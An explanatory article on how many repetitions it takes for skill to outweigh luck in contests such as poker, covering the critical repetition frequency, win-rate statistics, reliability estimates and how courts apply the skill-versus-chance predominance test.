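# Telling skill from luck in repeated contests, and how many repetitions it takes

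## Why a winning record can be luck

Many contests mix skill with chance. In poker and backgammon the chance comes from cards and dice, and in share trading or election forecasting it comes from events that nobody could have foreseen. Someone who finishes ahead may be good, lucky or both, and the final score alone is seldom enough to tell which. Repetition makes it easier to tell, because good and bad luck partly cancel over many rounds while a real advantage keeps adding up. How many rounds it takes depends on the game and the size of the advantage, and in poker it often takes thousands.

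Poker has the richest data, because companies collect and sell the records of hands played online. For *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) bought a year of these records, covering 76.9 million hands and 611,484 accounts. They define skill broadly, as anything other than chance that affects a player's performance, including knowing the odds and staying sober. A testable consequence of this definition is that in a game of pure chance without fees, every player's expected winnings are zero, and past results normally do not help predict later ones.

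Skill in this sense is always relative to the opponents. Two chess players of exactly equal strength have even chances against each other, however well they both play. *Ludometrics* (2018) describes how Elias and colleagues turn this into a measure of a whole game. The measure is the length of the longest possible line of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. The line might have 10 or 15 players for chess and two or three for the dice game Yahtzee. Its length depends on who plays the game as well as on the rules. People also tend to seek opponents near their own level, and Potter van Loon and colleagues point out that this gives chance more influence over the result, even in chess and bridge. A poker player who moves to a tougher table can lose their entire advantage without playing any worse.

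### Poker and its units

In Texas Hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each round from one shuffle to the next is called a hand. Before the deal, two players must place bets, the larger of which is called the big blind. Each player then gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in three stages, with betting before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold, giving up the hand and any money already bet. The pot goes to the last player left or, if several stay to the end, to whoever can make the best five-card combination from their two private cards and the five shared ones.

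In a cash game, chips stand for money and a player can leave after any hand. In a tournament, everyone pays an entry fee for chips that have no cash value, and the prizes depend on the order in which players run out of chips. Cash-game results usually appear as a win rate in bb/100, the average number of big blinds won per 100 hands. A player who wins $20 over 400 hands with a $2 big blind has won 10 big blinds, or 2.5 bb/100.

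The operator makes its money from the rake, a cut of the pot. On the site in the 2015 study, the rake was 5% up to a cap, and the operator took nothing from hands that ended in the first round of betting. The rake makes "winning" ambiguous, because a player can be better than most of the table and still lose money. Only 32% of the accounts finished ahead after the rake, while 37.5% would have done so without it.

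This ambiguity came up in a federal prosecution over a New York poker room, where the government's expert, the econometrician David DeRosa, argued that skill cannot predominate in a game that so few people beat. Judge Jack Weinstein set out the argument in his opinion, *United States v. Dicristina* (2012). DeRosa's test is the right one for somebody thinking of playing for a living, but it is a poor measure of skill, since an operator could turn winners into losers by raising the rake, even if nobody played differently. Potter van Loon and colleagues add the rake back before they compare players.

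### A coin with a small advantage

Suppose a coin lands heads 52% of the time, and a player wins one unit on heads and loses one on tails. The player's edge is the expected value of a toss, meaning the average result over a very long run, which is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 units. Each toss pays either +1 or −1, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance between a result and its expected value, is almost exactly 1.

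Over n tosses the expected total is 0.04 × n. The chance swings grow more slowly, because lucky and unlucky tosses partly cancel. When the tosses do not influence one another, the squares of their standard deviations add up, so the squared standard deviation of the total is about n. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the swings, is therefore about √n.

| Tosses | Expected total (units) | Standard deviation of total | Chance of being ahead, 52% coin | Chance of being ahead, fair coin |
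|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 43% | 38% |
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 62% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 32 | 89% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 100 | 99.997% | 50% |

The first row falls below 50% because ten tosses often end level (24% of the time with the 52% coin). After 100 tosses, the player with the better coin is still behind 31% of the time, and almost half of the people tossing a fair coin are ahead, so being ahead at that point is very weak evidence of having a better coin. After 10,000 tosses, only about three in 100,000 players with the 52% coin would not be ahead. For this coin, the expected total equals its standard deviation at 624 tosses. This number is called the critical repetition frequency.

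Bad luck isn't made up for later, although people sometimes take the "law of averages" to mean that it is. The typical gap between the total and its expected value grows down the table, from 3 units to 100, and luck shrinks only relative to the expected total. *Game Volatility at Baccarat* gives an example from the casino's side, with an edge of 1.25% of each bet. After 100 one-unit bets, the casino expects to be 1.25 units up, with a standard deviation of 10. After a million bets, it expects to be 12,500 units up, with a standard deviation of 1,000. By then the casino's expected win is much larger than the typical swing from luck, even though the players' losing streaks have not evened out.

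The average result per toss is the total divided by n, and the typical error of that average is called its standard error. For this coin it is about 1/√n, or 0.1 after 100 tosses and 0.01 after 10,000. An average falls within one standard error of the true value about 68% of the time and within two about 95% of the time. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many tosses, and so does detecting an edge half as large with the same confidence.

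This arithmetic assumes that the tosses are independent. If results are linked, for example because a single market crash hits every trade in a portfolio, a thousand results can provide much less information than a thousand independent tosses.

### The same arithmetic at a poker table

Potter van Loon and colleagues ran a test much like the coin experiment with real poker hands. They took the best 1% and the worst 1% of players by their results in the first six months, adjusted for how much each player had played and how widely the results swung. They then drew equal numbers of hands at random from each group's next six months and compared the totals, repeating this 25,000 times for each number of hands. The top group had a large average advantage of 21.2 big blinds per 100 hands, but it was still behind 47% of the time over 10 hands, 43% over 100, 29% over 1,000 and 4% over 10,000.

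Those percentages are also consistent with a standard deviation of about 12 big blinds per hand for the *difference* between the two groups, far larger than the expected difference of about 0.2. If both groups' results vary about equally, a single player's standard deviation is roughly 8.5 big blinds per hand. The standard error of a win rate is then about 85 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) after 100 hands, 27 after 1,000 and 8.5 after 10,000. A player whose true win rate is 5 bb/100 would need something like 115,000 hands for that rate to be two standard errors above zero.

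Few of the accounts came near that. The median account had 71 hands in the data, and 59% had fewer than 100, though many of these people probably also played at stakes the study did not cover. The highest win rate, 15,000 bb/100, came from a lucky player who had played one or two hands. Ranking players by raw win rate puts the shortest records at both the top and the bottom.

### Looking only at the winners

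Luck is more misleading when someone picks out the best records afterwards. Imagine 1,000 people, half with a fair coin and half with the 52% coin, who each toss 100 times. About 48 of them will get 60 heads or more, and about 14 of those 48 will have the fair coin and therefore no edge. If those 48 people each toss another 100 times, they will average between 51 and 52 heads. Nobody has become worse, but the group was selected partly for luck, which does not carry over. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of less extreme results to follow extreme ones when results depend partly on chance.

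In the *Dicristina* case, the defence's expert, the economist Randal Heeb, plotted a year of winnings for the ten biggest winners and ten biggest losers at one level of online stakes. The winners' lines climbed almost without a break, which Heeb took as a sign of skill. DeRosa showed that coin tosses can produce much the same picture, and Heeb conceded it. A steep line proves little about skill when the player was chosen for having won the most. The opinion includes a simulation with 1,000 players and 100,000 trials each. With a fair coin and one-unit stakes, the ten luckiest players in a group that size would typically all finish more than 700 units ahead.

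As Weinstein noted, Heeb showed the same poker players coming out on top again in a new set of hands, whereas a new round of coin tosses would put different tossers on top. That reply is much stronger than the graph, because the second set of hands played no part in choosing the players.

### Why courts care

The question matters in practice because many legal systems treat a game differently depending on whether skill or chance predominates. Organising a game of chance is often illegal or needs a licence, and many countries tax winnings from such games differently. *Better Good Than Lucky* (2024), an American law review note, reports that most US states use this predominance test, there called the dominant factor test. A few apply stricter tests. New York's penal law, for instance, covers any contest whose outcome depends "in a material degree" on chance, even if skill matters too. Courts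 in several states have held that any element of chance is enough, which would make even chess a game of chance if the players draw lots for the first move.

Countries disagree on whether poker is a game of skill. *Measuring skill and chance in games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2017) lists Austria, Israel and Russia among those that have classed it as one, and reports that German courts still referred to a 1906 ruling that it is a game of chance. The answer depends partly on which players a court considers. According to Bewersdorff's *Games of Chance vs. Games of Skill*, German courts look at the skill an average player can reach, so an expert's results would not settle the question there. In 2012, Judge Weinstein held that skill predominates in poker and threw out the conviction. An appeals court reversed his decision without ruling on skill and chance.

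In some places, the distinction between skill and chance has recently come to matter much less in law. India's courts had protected games of skill such as rummy for decades (Supreme Court Observer, *Prohibition of betting and gambling*), but a 2025 law banned online games for money whatever their mix of skill and chance. In May 2026 the country's Supreme Court held that staking money on the uncertain outcome of any game is betting and gambling (A2Z Taxcorp, *Supreme Court*, 2026). In June 2026 Pennsylvania's highest court decided that the "skill games" in the state's bars and corner shops are slot machines, and that a minor element of skill doesn't change this (Caruso, Meyer and White, *Skill games are slot machines, must adhere to Pa.’s gambling law*, 2026). In California, the test is still whether skill or chance predominates (*Bet On Luck*, 2026).

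Where the test is still used, agreeing that "predominantly" means more than 50% leaves open a question that Duersch and colleagues put as "50 percent of what?" Potter van Loon and colleagues found no legislator who prescribes how to test for predominance, and the answer depends heavily on how much play counts as "the game". It could be a single hand, an evening, a tax year or a lifetime, and courts and expert witnesses have disagreed about which to use. With the 52% coin, the result of one toss is almost pure chance, but over 10,000 tosses the better coin practically always wins.

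## The critical repetition frequency

In *Quantifying Skill in Games*, Fiedler and Rock (2009) looked for the number of hands at which skill overtakes chance, rather than choosing an amount of play in advance. They call this number the critical repetition frequency (CRF). In their view, a game that mixes skill and chance starts as a game of chance and becomes a game of skill for those who play long enough.

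*Die Geschicklichkeitskomponente beim Pokerspiel* (Fiedler, 2012), a talk on the skill component in poker, illustrated the idea with testimony from a 2005 North Carolina case. A lawyer asked Cooke, a professional poker player testifying as an expert witness, what might happen if they played a single hand. Cooke replied that the lawyer would have a chance of winning, but answered "You're dead!" for 1,000 hands.

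### Deriving the threshold

Let μ be a player's edge per hand and σ the standard deviation per hand, both in big blinds. After n hands the expected total is n × μ, and the typical chance swing in that total is σ × √n, for the same reason as with the coin. Fiedler and Rock use the first quantity as their measure of skill and the second as their measure of chance. Jafari, who works through the derivation in a diploma thesis on poker, gives their condition for a game of skill as

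skill / (skill + chance) > 50%

The share is exactly 50% when skill and chance are equal. Writing n* for the number of hands at which that happens:

n* × μ = σ × √n*

√n* = σ / μ

n* = (σ / μ)²

For a losing player μ is negative, and only its size matters. For the 52% coin, the formula gives the 624 tosses mentioned earlier.

The same condition gives a skill share of √n / (√n + √n*) for any other amount of play n. The share rises slowly, with no jump at the CRF. A player needs four times the CRF for a share of two-thirds and 81 times the CRF for a share of 90%.

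At the CRF, a winning player's expected total is one standard deviation above zero. If totals follow a normal distribution, which is a good approximation after thousands of hands, the player is ahead about 84% of the time. So at the point where skill and chance supposedly count equally, roughly one winning player in six is still behind, and roughly one losing player in six is still ahead.

Fiedler's slides contain a stricter version, with an extra factor λ that Fiedler calls a significance coefficient:

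n* = (λ × σ / μ)²

Setting λ to 2 and 3 reproduces the thresholds that the slides label 95.5% and 99.7%. With λ = 2 the threshold is four times as high as with λ = 1, and a winning player who reaches it is ahead about 98% of the time. That makes it a test of significance, marking the point where a player's expected result would stand out clearly from luck. The skill share at that point is two-thirds, although the same slides describe the CRF as the point where the result depends half on luck and half on skill.

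### The estimates for poker

Fiedler and Rock calculated the CRF from the results of 51,761 online players. According to Fiedler's slides, the players came from two large sites, PokerStars and PartyPoker, in April and May 2008. They played medium-stakes no-limit hold'em, in which a player may bet everything they have on the table. From this work, Fiedler and Oade (2011) reported in *The Role of Skill and Chance in Poker* that the median player loses 32 big blinds per 100 hands and reaches the CRF after about 1,000 hands. A player who wins 10 big blinds per 100 hands needs about 30,000 hands.

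These two figures are inconsistent. Rearranging the formula gives σ = μ × √n*, so the median player's figures imply a standard deviation of 0.32 × √1,000, or about 10 big blinds per hand, and the winner's imply 0.10 × √30,000, or about 17. Standard deviations do differ between players, since some play far more large pots than others. But 17 is about double the 8.6 that Fiedler's slides list for these 51,761 players, which is close to the roughly 8.5 implied by the results of Potter van Loon and colleagues. If both players had the same standard deviation, the winner's threshold should be about 10 times the median player's (3.2 squared), but the published one is 30 times as high.

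A possible explanation is in the slides, which list an edge of 0.6354 per hand for the 2008 players and thresholds of 737 and 1,658 hands. The formula gives exactly these thresholds with λ = 2 and λ = 3. With λ = 2 and the same standard deviation, someone who wins 10 big blinds per 100 hands needs about 29,750 hands, and the 30,000 very probably comes from this. But 0.6354 is almost exactly twice 0.32, so the median player's loss seems to be given in two different units.

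Poker software of the time often counted winnings in "big bets", which are worth two big blinds each and are also abbreviated to BB. If the 32 was in big bets, the median player was losing about 64 big blinds per 100 hands, and both published thresholds are strict. If it was in big blinds, the median player's threshold is the plain CRF and the winner's is the strict one. Either way, the two published thresholds exaggerate the difference between losing 32 and winning 10 big blinds.

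With a standard deviation of 8.6 big blinds per hand throughout, the thresholds are as follows.

| Expected result per 100 hands | Plain CRF (λ = 1) | Strict version (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 64 big blinds | 180 hands | 730 hands |
| Loses 32 big blinds | 730 | 2,900 |
| Wins 10 big blinds | 7,400 | 30,000 |
| Wins 5 big blinds | 30,000 | 119,000 |
| Wins 1 big blind | 744,000 | 3 million |
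| Breaks even | never | never |

So on the definition that Fiedler and Rock started from, a player winning 10 bb/100 needs about 7,400 hands, a quarter of the published number. (Potter van Loon and colleagues arrived at about 1,500 hands with a different criterion.)

Fiedler's slides also report a second survey, of more than 250,000 PokerStars players in April and May 2009. The thresholds again fit λ = 2 and range from 591 to 5,063 hands. Fixed-limit hold'em, in which the rules set the size of each bet, had the lowest thresholds. Its players had smaller edges than those in most of the no-limit games, but the threshold was lower because the standard deviation was only about 3 big blinds per hand, compared with 5.5 to 10 in no-limit. At six-player no-limit tables, the threshold rose with the stakes, from 2,378 hands with a big blind of $0.25 to 5,063 with a big blind of $10.

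Stronger opposition has a similar effect, according to Jafari's account of the 2009 paper. The most experienced groups needed up to 50 times as many hands as beginners, because players of similar ability can win little from one another.

### Whose play counts

Fiedler and Rock concluded in 2009 that poker is a game of skill, "but only for this sample". Fiedler and Oade argued that the law should consider the average player, and that the crucial question was whether this player plays at least 1,000 hands. If so, the game they had studied would pass the predominance test.

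Nobody had good figures on how much people played online poker, so Fiedler's group collected them. For six months in 2009 and 2010, the group recorded who was sitting at the cash-game tables of five poker sites that together had about 65% of the market. Fiedler (2012) described the database to a Canadian working group on online gambling in *The Online Poker Database of the University of Hamburg (OPD-UHH)*. The database covers 4.6 million player names and records the stakes, the length of each session and the number of tables played at once. It does not record winnings, so the 1,000-hand threshold still depended on the much smaller survey of 2008.

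An online table deals about 75 hands an hour, so 1,000 hands take a little over 13 hours at a single table. At a casino table dealing 30 hands an hour, they take 33 hours. Fiedler reported that the average player had played for only 4.88 hours and concluded that poker is a game of chance. *The Market for Onlinepoker*, a University of Hamburg page summarising the project, repeats the conclusion that most gamblers don't reach the CRF and that the law should therefore treat poker as a game of chance.

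This "average" is a median, and the 4.88 hours are for PokerStars alone. Across all five sites, the group's table gives a median of 4.87 hours and a mean of 24.24. The mean is five times as high because the most active 10% of players account for 65% of all the hours. At 75 hands an hour, the median comes to about 365 hands and the mean to about 1,800. With the same data and threshold, poker therefore counts as a game of chance if the average player is defined by the median, but as a game of skill if the mean is used.

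One reason to use the median is that a few people who play all day shouldn't decide what the game is for everybody else, but the median doesn't show how much of the poker is played by heavier players. The 13-hour mark lies between the 65th and 70th percentiles of playing time, so nearly a third of the players passed it. The percentiles in Fiedler's slides imply that this third did roughly nine-tenths of all the playing. The minority who went beyond 1,000 hands played most of the hands.

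The German courts' focus on the average player doesn't obviously settle the choice. A 1955 ruling cited by Bewersdorff excluded play based on complicated calculations, because what counts is how people really play. That rule covers how well the average player plays, but not how long they play or over what period. Six months of records omit everything a player did before and afterwards, as well as play under another name or on another site. In *Dicristina*, also in 2012, Judge Weinstein took the opposite view of the facts from Fiedler and held that tournament players easily play enough hands for skill to predominate.

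The comparison is also weak because the hours and the threshold describe different players. The figure of 1,000 hands came from middling stakes, while games with a big blind of $1 or less make up 89% of the player counts in the database. For six-player no-limit tables with a big blind of $0.25, the 2009 survey's threshold of 2,378 hands would take about 32 hours, which is more than the mean playing time. The plain CRF for the same game is about 600 hands, or eight hours, which is well below the mean.

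Heavy players also tend to face one another, which can raise their CRFs far above 1,000 hands. A sounder test would compare each player's number of hands with that player's CRF and count how many players exceed theirs. This would require data on both winnings and playing time for the same people.

### Bad players, equal players and roulette

In the table of thresholds, the worst players reach the CRF first. Fiedler and Oade called the 1,000 hands surprisingly low and explained it by the median player's heavy losses, since a lack of skill also soon outweighs chance. This is consistent with defining skill as whatever isn't chance, but it has an odd legal consequence. A site full of people who barely know the rules would offer a game of skill after a few hundred hands, but it would offer a game of chance if they all took lessons and became equally good.

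At the other extreme, a player who breaks even never reaches the threshold. If nine equally strong experts played each other for a lifetime, chance would decide all their results by this measure. That is defensible as a statement about who wins, since skill is relative and none of the nine has an advantage, but it is less convincing as a description of how they play.

The rake causes a more serious problem. Fiedler and Oade describe their measure of skill as the player's *net* expected value, which includes the effect of the operator's fee. In roulette, a gambler who keeps betting one unit on red at a single-zero wheel loses an average of 1/37 of a unit per spin, with a standard deviation of almost exactly one unit. The formula gives a CRF of 1,368 spins, after which roulette would count as a game of skill, even though nothing the gambler does changes the expected result. The formula makes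 sense only for an edge over other players, with the fee added back.

Treating the whole standard deviation as luck is also questionable. *Luck vs. skill in poker* (2014) compares poker players to baseball pitchers, whose results may vary widely from day to day without luck playing a major role. A tired or angry poker player may likewise play much worse than usual, and the formula counts the difference as luck. Players also influence the size of their swings by how they bet, so two people with the same edge can have quite different CRFs if one prefers large pots.

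Even with a sound definition, it is hard to tell whether a particular player has reached the threshold, because the true edge is unknown. It can be estimated from the player's recorded win rate, but at the plain CRF the standard error of that estimate, σ / √n*, is as large as the edge itself. If a player's true rate is 10 bb/100, the recorded rate after 7,400 hands will fall between 0 and 20 bb/100 about two-thirds of the time. Putting 20 into the formula gives a CRF of about 1,900 hands, while putting in 0 implies that the player can never reach it.

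### Half of what

The 50% in the definition comes from comparing the expected total with one standard deviation, a choice that nothing in poker requires. The average size of a swing, ignoring its direction, would work as well. It is about 20% smaller than the standard deviation, so using it would lower every threshold by 36%. The strict version quadruples the original thresholds.

Bewersdorff uses the probability of winning to identify the point where skill and chance each decide half of the games. In a symmetric two-player game, each player wins half of the games that chance decides. If chance decides half of all games and the better player wins the rest, that player wins 75% overall. Skill therefore predominates if the better player wins more than 75% of games, provided that both are the kind of player relevant under the law.

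One can apply this reasoning to a long session by counting being ahead at the end as a win. The player at 10 bb/100 is ahead 75% of the time after about 3,400 hands, less than half the plain CRF. At the CRF, the player is ahead 84% of the time, and the same reasoning gives a skill share of about 68%.

Poker looks less like a game of skill under another definition. Duersch and colleagues rate players with a version of the Elo system, which chess uses to turn past results into ratings that predict who will win. The wider the spread of ratings in a game, the more skill matters. Their halfway mark is "50%-chess", a mixture of chess and pure chance, and poker falls below it, as do most of the popular online games they examined. They measure skill in single contests, so their result doesn't contradict a finding that skill outweighs luck over thousands of hands. But legislators who write "predominantly"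 into a statute leave open which definition applies.

Fiedler and Rock used the CRF both to apply the predominance test and to criticise it. Fiedler went further in a later talk, arguing that the CRF translates the test exactly, so its difficulties are difficulties with the test itself. One is that the threshold is very sensitive to the players' edges, which change constantly. According to the University of Hamburg's *Skill in Poker* page, which summarises the 2008 study, the study's result depends heavily on the sample, because players learn and inexperienced newcomers join. A new set of players could therefore make a lawful game unlawful without any change to its rules. The page also treats the maximum CRF for a game of skill as a normative question, which only a court or a statute can answer.

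Fiedler also argued that if poker becomes a game of skill only after 1,000 hands, everyone has to play a game of chance first, and a ban on games of chance would apply to the opening hours of a game that later becomes legal. Fiedler would prefer the law to depend on whether a game harms society, and regards its potential for addiction as the best predictor of that harm. In Fiedler's view, a larger share of skill doesn't make a game less addictive.

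## Other thresholds and the repetitions they require

The CRF marks the point at which a player's expected total equals one standard deviation. A court may prefer to know when the better of two players will usually be in front, and someone thinking of playing for a living may want solid evidence of an edge. The answers range from hundreds of hands to hundreds of thousands, but they all come from one formula:

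n = c × (σ / edge)²

As before, σ is the standard deviation per hand. The constant c and the edge used in the formula both depend on the question. Halving the edge always quadruples the number of hands required. The last column of the table assumes an edge of 5 bb/100 and a standard deviation of 8.5 big blinds per hand.

| Question | Constant c | Edge in the formula | Hands at 5 bb/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
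| When does a player's expected total equal one standard deviation (the CRF)? | 1 | The player's own edge | 29,000 |
| When is the better of two players ahead 75% of the time? | 0.91 | The gap between the two players | 26,000 each |
| When does a test at the 5% level detect one player's edge 80% of the time? | 7.85 | The player's own edge | 227,000 |
| When does the same kind of test detect the gap between two players 80% of the time? | 15.7 | The gap between the two players | 454,000 each |
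| When do real differences account for half of the variation between players' records (a reliability of one half)? | 1 | The standard deviation of true edges among the players | 29,000 |

### Ahead 75% of the time

Potter van Loon and colleagues say that skill predominates once the better player is ahead more than 75% of the time. Their reasoning is the same as Bewersdorff's. If skill decides a contest with probability π and chance decides it otherwise, the better player's overall probability of winning is

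p = π + (1 − π) / 2

If π is 50%, p is 75%. In simulated contests between the top and bottom 1% of players, skill's share under the formula is 14% over 100 hands, 42% over 1,000 and 92% over 10,000.

The constant for this criterion follows from the coin arithmetic. If two players' expected winnings differ by d big blinds per hand, their totals after n hands each differ by n × d on average. Luck affects both totals, so the standard deviation of the difference is σ × √(2n). A normally distributed quantity is above zero 75% of the time when its average is 0.674 standard deviations above zero. Setting n × d equal to 0.674 × σ × √(2n) gives n = 0.91 × (σ / d)².

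The simulations reached 75% after 1,471 hands, rounded to 1,500 in the paper. For the top and bottom 1%, d is 0.212 big blinds per hand (21.2 bb/100), and with a standard deviation of 8.5 the formula gives about 1,460 hands. The agreement between the formula and the simulations is partly circular, because the 8.5 came from the same simulations. But the 8.6 in Fiedler's slides comes from a separate survey, and it gives about 1,500 hands.

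This criterion and the CRF have almost the same constant. A player who wins 10 bb/100 has a CRF of about 7,400 hands. This is five times the figure from the simulations, mainly because the simulations compare players whose win rates differ by 21.2 bb/100.

That gap depends on how one picks the players. Potter van Loon and colleagues included only players with at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, and ranked them by win rate divided by its standard error. When they ranked the same players by plain win rate, which luck affects more, the threshold rose from 1,471 to 2,139 hands.

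Comparing the top and bottom 10% raised the threshold further, to 6,512 hands with the adjusted ranking and 7,293 with the plain one. The adjusted groups were 10.1 bb/100 apart, a little less than half the gap between the top and bottom 1%. The formula predicts that this smaller gap requires 4.4 times as many hands, which matches the increase from 1,471 to 6,512.

The figure of 1,500 hands applies to two extreme groups. Two regular players who are 5 bb/100 apart would need about 26,000 hands each. The study used the top and bottom 1% to make sure that the supposedly better player really was better. That is sensible, but it also makes skill show sooner than it would between typical opponents.

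Other features of the study raise the threshold. The two groups mostly played against other people rather than each other, and Potter van Loon and colleagues expect skill to show sooner when strong players face weak ones directly. The minimum of 1,000 hands also excluded most beginners, who would probably have widened the gap between the groups. However, the simulations treat hands as independent, so the threshold would be too low if good and bad results come in runs.

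At 60 to 80 hands an hour, 1,500 hands take 19 to 25 hours at one table, or four to six evenings. Someone who plays several tables at once could finish them in one or two sessions. Even after 1,500 hands, the better group is more than 10 bb/100 behind in 16% of the simulated contests.

The 75% rule also treats every win by the weaker player as a sign of chance. If one chess player beats another in 60% of their decisive games, the formula gives skill a share of only 20%, although chess has no cards or dice. The weaker player may have won the other games because the stronger one made mistakes. The rule therefore measures the difference in skill between two players as well as the luck in the game.

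*The dominance of skill in online poker* (2023), a study of 91,439 players and more than 85 million hands, suggests that the legal question should be whether skilled players dominate the game, rather than whether skill dominates its outcomes. This would shift attention from the length of one player's record to the mix of people at the tables.

### Detecting an edge

The 75% threshold falls well short of proving who is better. After 1,471 hands each, a guess that the player in front is better would be wrong a quarter of the time, even with players as far apart as the top and bottom 1%.

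A conventional statistical test is stricter. Statisticians assume that a player has no edge, and reject this assumption only if the recorded win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. They call this a test at the 5% level because luck alone produces a result that extreme 5% of the time.

This rule limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the test will notice a real edge. The probability that it does is called its power, and researchers often aim for 80%. To reach 80%, the true edge has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the 1.96 line, because 80% of normally distributed results are higher than 0.84 standard errors below their average. The edge must therefore be 2.80 standard errors from zero. The standard error is σ / √n, so

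n = 2.80² × (σ / μ)² = 7.85 × (σ / μ)²

A comparison of two players needs twice as many hands from each, because both records contain luck. This gives the constant of 15.7.

To detect the gap of 21.2 bb/100 with 80% power, a test needs about 25,000 hands from each player, 17 times the 1,471 that the 75% criterion requires. With 1,471 hands each, the test would detect the gap about 10% of the time.

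A single player who wins 5 bb/100 needs about 227,000 hands, or roughly 3,000 hours at one online table dealing 75 hands an hour. As calculated earlier, the player's true win rate is two standard errors above zero after 115,000 hands. But the recorded rate will be lower than the true rate half the time, so the test's power at that point is only about 50%.

At 2.5 bb/100, the requirement rises to about 907,000 hands, more than the roughly 765,000 played by the busiest account in Potter van Loon and colleagues' data. The calculation also assumes that the player's edge stays the same, which is doubtful over such a long time because players improve and their opponents change.

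Even a positive result from a low-power test is misleading, because the recorded win rate greatly overstates the player's edge. After 10,000 hands, a player whose true rate is 5 bb/100 has about a 9% chance of passing, and to pass must record at least 16.7 bb/100, more than three times the true rate.

### Reliability

Tests and thresholds for one player say little about how far to trust a whole table of results. Reliability is the share of the variation between players' records that comes from real differences between them. If everyone plays n hands, luck adds a variance of σ²/n to the records (the variance is the squared standard deviation). With τ for the standard deviation of the players' true edges,

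reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n) = n / (n + k), where k = σ² / τ²

The number k is also the number of hands at which reliability reaches one half.

The blog post *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* reproduces baseball analyst Phil Birnbaum's explanation of a method from a fellow analyst known as Tom Tango. In seasons up to 2009, the share of games won by major-league teams that played at least 160 games had a standard deviation of 0.070, or about 11 wins in a full season.

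If every game were a fair coin toss, luck would produce a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 162), or about 0.039, over a 162-game season. The variances of talent and luck add up to the variance of performance, so the standard deviation of talent is √(0.070² − 0.039²), or about 0.058. Luck has the same standard deviation as talent after about 74 games, since √(0.25 / 74) is also about 0.058. So k is 74, and a full season's results have a reliability of 162 / (162 + 74), or about 69%.

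This number also shows how much to discount a team's record. Tango's method adds 74 games of average results, 37 wins and 37 losses, to the team's record. A record of 100 wins and 62 losses becomes 137 and 99, which gives an estimated talent of 0.581, or 94 wins in a season. A team that starts with two wins and six losses gets an estimate of 0.476, close to average, because eight games are very little evidence of talent.

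Birnbaum doubted that the same figure of 74 games could be right for both a full season and an eight-game record, but the algebra showed that it was. A reader of *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* explains that the best way to combine two estimates is to weight each by its precision. The precision of a team's record grows in proportion to the games played, while the precision of the league average as an estimate of the team's talent stays the same, so the average is always worth the same number of games. Another reader says that insurance actuaries use the same formula to decide how much weight to give a customer's claims history.

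The baseball model treats each team's talent as constant all season, although a team is stronger with its best pitcher and weaker when its stars are injured. It also models luck as a fair coin flip, but this simplification matters less, since a team that wins 60% of its games has 96% as much luck variance as an average team.

A third reader, who wrote a book on probability and Texas hold'em, objects to judging skill by the differences between competitors' results. Hundredths of a second may separate the runners in an Olympic 100-metre sprint, but this doesn't make the race a matter of luck. Reliability avoids this problem because it compares those differences with the variation due to luck. If each runner's times vary less from race to race than the gaps between runners, small differences can be very reliable.

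For poker, suppose the players' true win rates average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 bb/100. With a standard deviation per hand of 8.5 big blinds, k is about 7,200 hands, almost a hundred times the figure for baseball. A record of 20 bb/100 over 1,000 hands has a reliability of only 12%, so the best estimate of the player's true rate is about 2.4 bb/100. If the same result came from 50,000 hands, the estimate would be about 17.5 bb/100.

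If the true win rates had a standard deviation of only 5 bb/100, k would be 29,000. A record of the same length may therefore be much less reliable for comparing professionals of similar strength than for comparing players in a mixed group.

Reliability also predicts how well records from one period will match those from the next. If players' edges stay the same and everyone plays n hands in each period, the expected correlation between the two sets of win rates is n / (n + k).

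### Ratings for chess, poker and skat

Heidelberg University's press release *Skat and Poker* (2020) reports that the rating study by Duersch and colleagues used more than four million online games of chess, poker and skat, a popular German card game. It puts a chess novice at about 1,000 rating points and the world champion at more than 2,800.

The standard deviation of the ratings was over 170 points for chess, but no more than 30 for poker or skat. To make their 50%-chess benchmark, the researchers replaced every second chess game with a coin toss, which lowered the standard deviation to 45. Poker and skat therefore both fall below the benchmark, although German courts class skat as a game of skill.

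The press release adds that skill prevails in the long run. It says that after about a hundred games, a poker player who is one standard deviation better than an opponent is "75 per cent more likely" to have won more of them. This could mean a 75% chance of being ahead, which would match the criterion of Potter van Loon and colleagues. Read literally, it means that the better player is 1.75 times as likely as the opponent to be ahead, which is a chance of at most 64%.

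The first reading seems more likely. If the poker ratings use the usual chess scale, a lead of 30 points means winning just over 54% of games. This gives the better player about a 78% chance of winning more than half of 100 games, and a slightly smaller lead would give 75%. The hundred games are harder to compare with the thresholds measured in hands, because Heidelberg University doesn't say how many hands make up a game.

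### Heeb's analysis and the courts

The 75% rule had already been part of the evidence in the *Dicristina* case, where Randal Heeb arrived at much lower numbers. According to Weinstein, Heeb analysed 415 million hands of no-limit hold'em played on the site PokerStars between April 2010 and March 2011. Heeb divided the players at random into two groups and used the first to find which habits went along with winning, producing a skill index based on 240 statistics about how a person plays. Heeb then ranked the second group by this index and compared the higher-ranked half with the lower-ranked half.

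At stakes with a big blind of $2, the better half of players were ahead 90% of the time after 880 hands and 95% of the time after 1,399. After only 240 hands, or about eight hours at a live table, they were ahead 76% of the time, just over the 75% threshold. When Heeb compared the top 10% with the bottom 30%, the top group was ahead 88% of the time after 240 hands.

The 90% and 95% results are chances of being ahead, though the opinion describes them as levels of confidence, which are much harder to achieve. With a standard deviation of 8.5 big blinds per hand, the results imply a gap of a little over 50 bb/100 between the two halves. Even with a gap that large, a test at the 5% level would need about 4,200 hands from each player for 80% power.

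That gap is surprisingly large. Potter van Loon and colleagues found only 21.2 bb/100 between the top and bottom 1%, who should be much further apart than the two halves of the field. They point out that Heeb probably exaggerated the gap by measuring the players' style and results on the same hands. Someone who gets strong cards will bet more aggressively and also win more. That aggression raises their skill index, although the cards caused both the aggression and the winnings. Dividing the players into two groups doesn't solve this, because each person's index and results still come from the same cards. Heeb could have avoided the problem by calculating each player's index from one set of hands and measuring their results on another.

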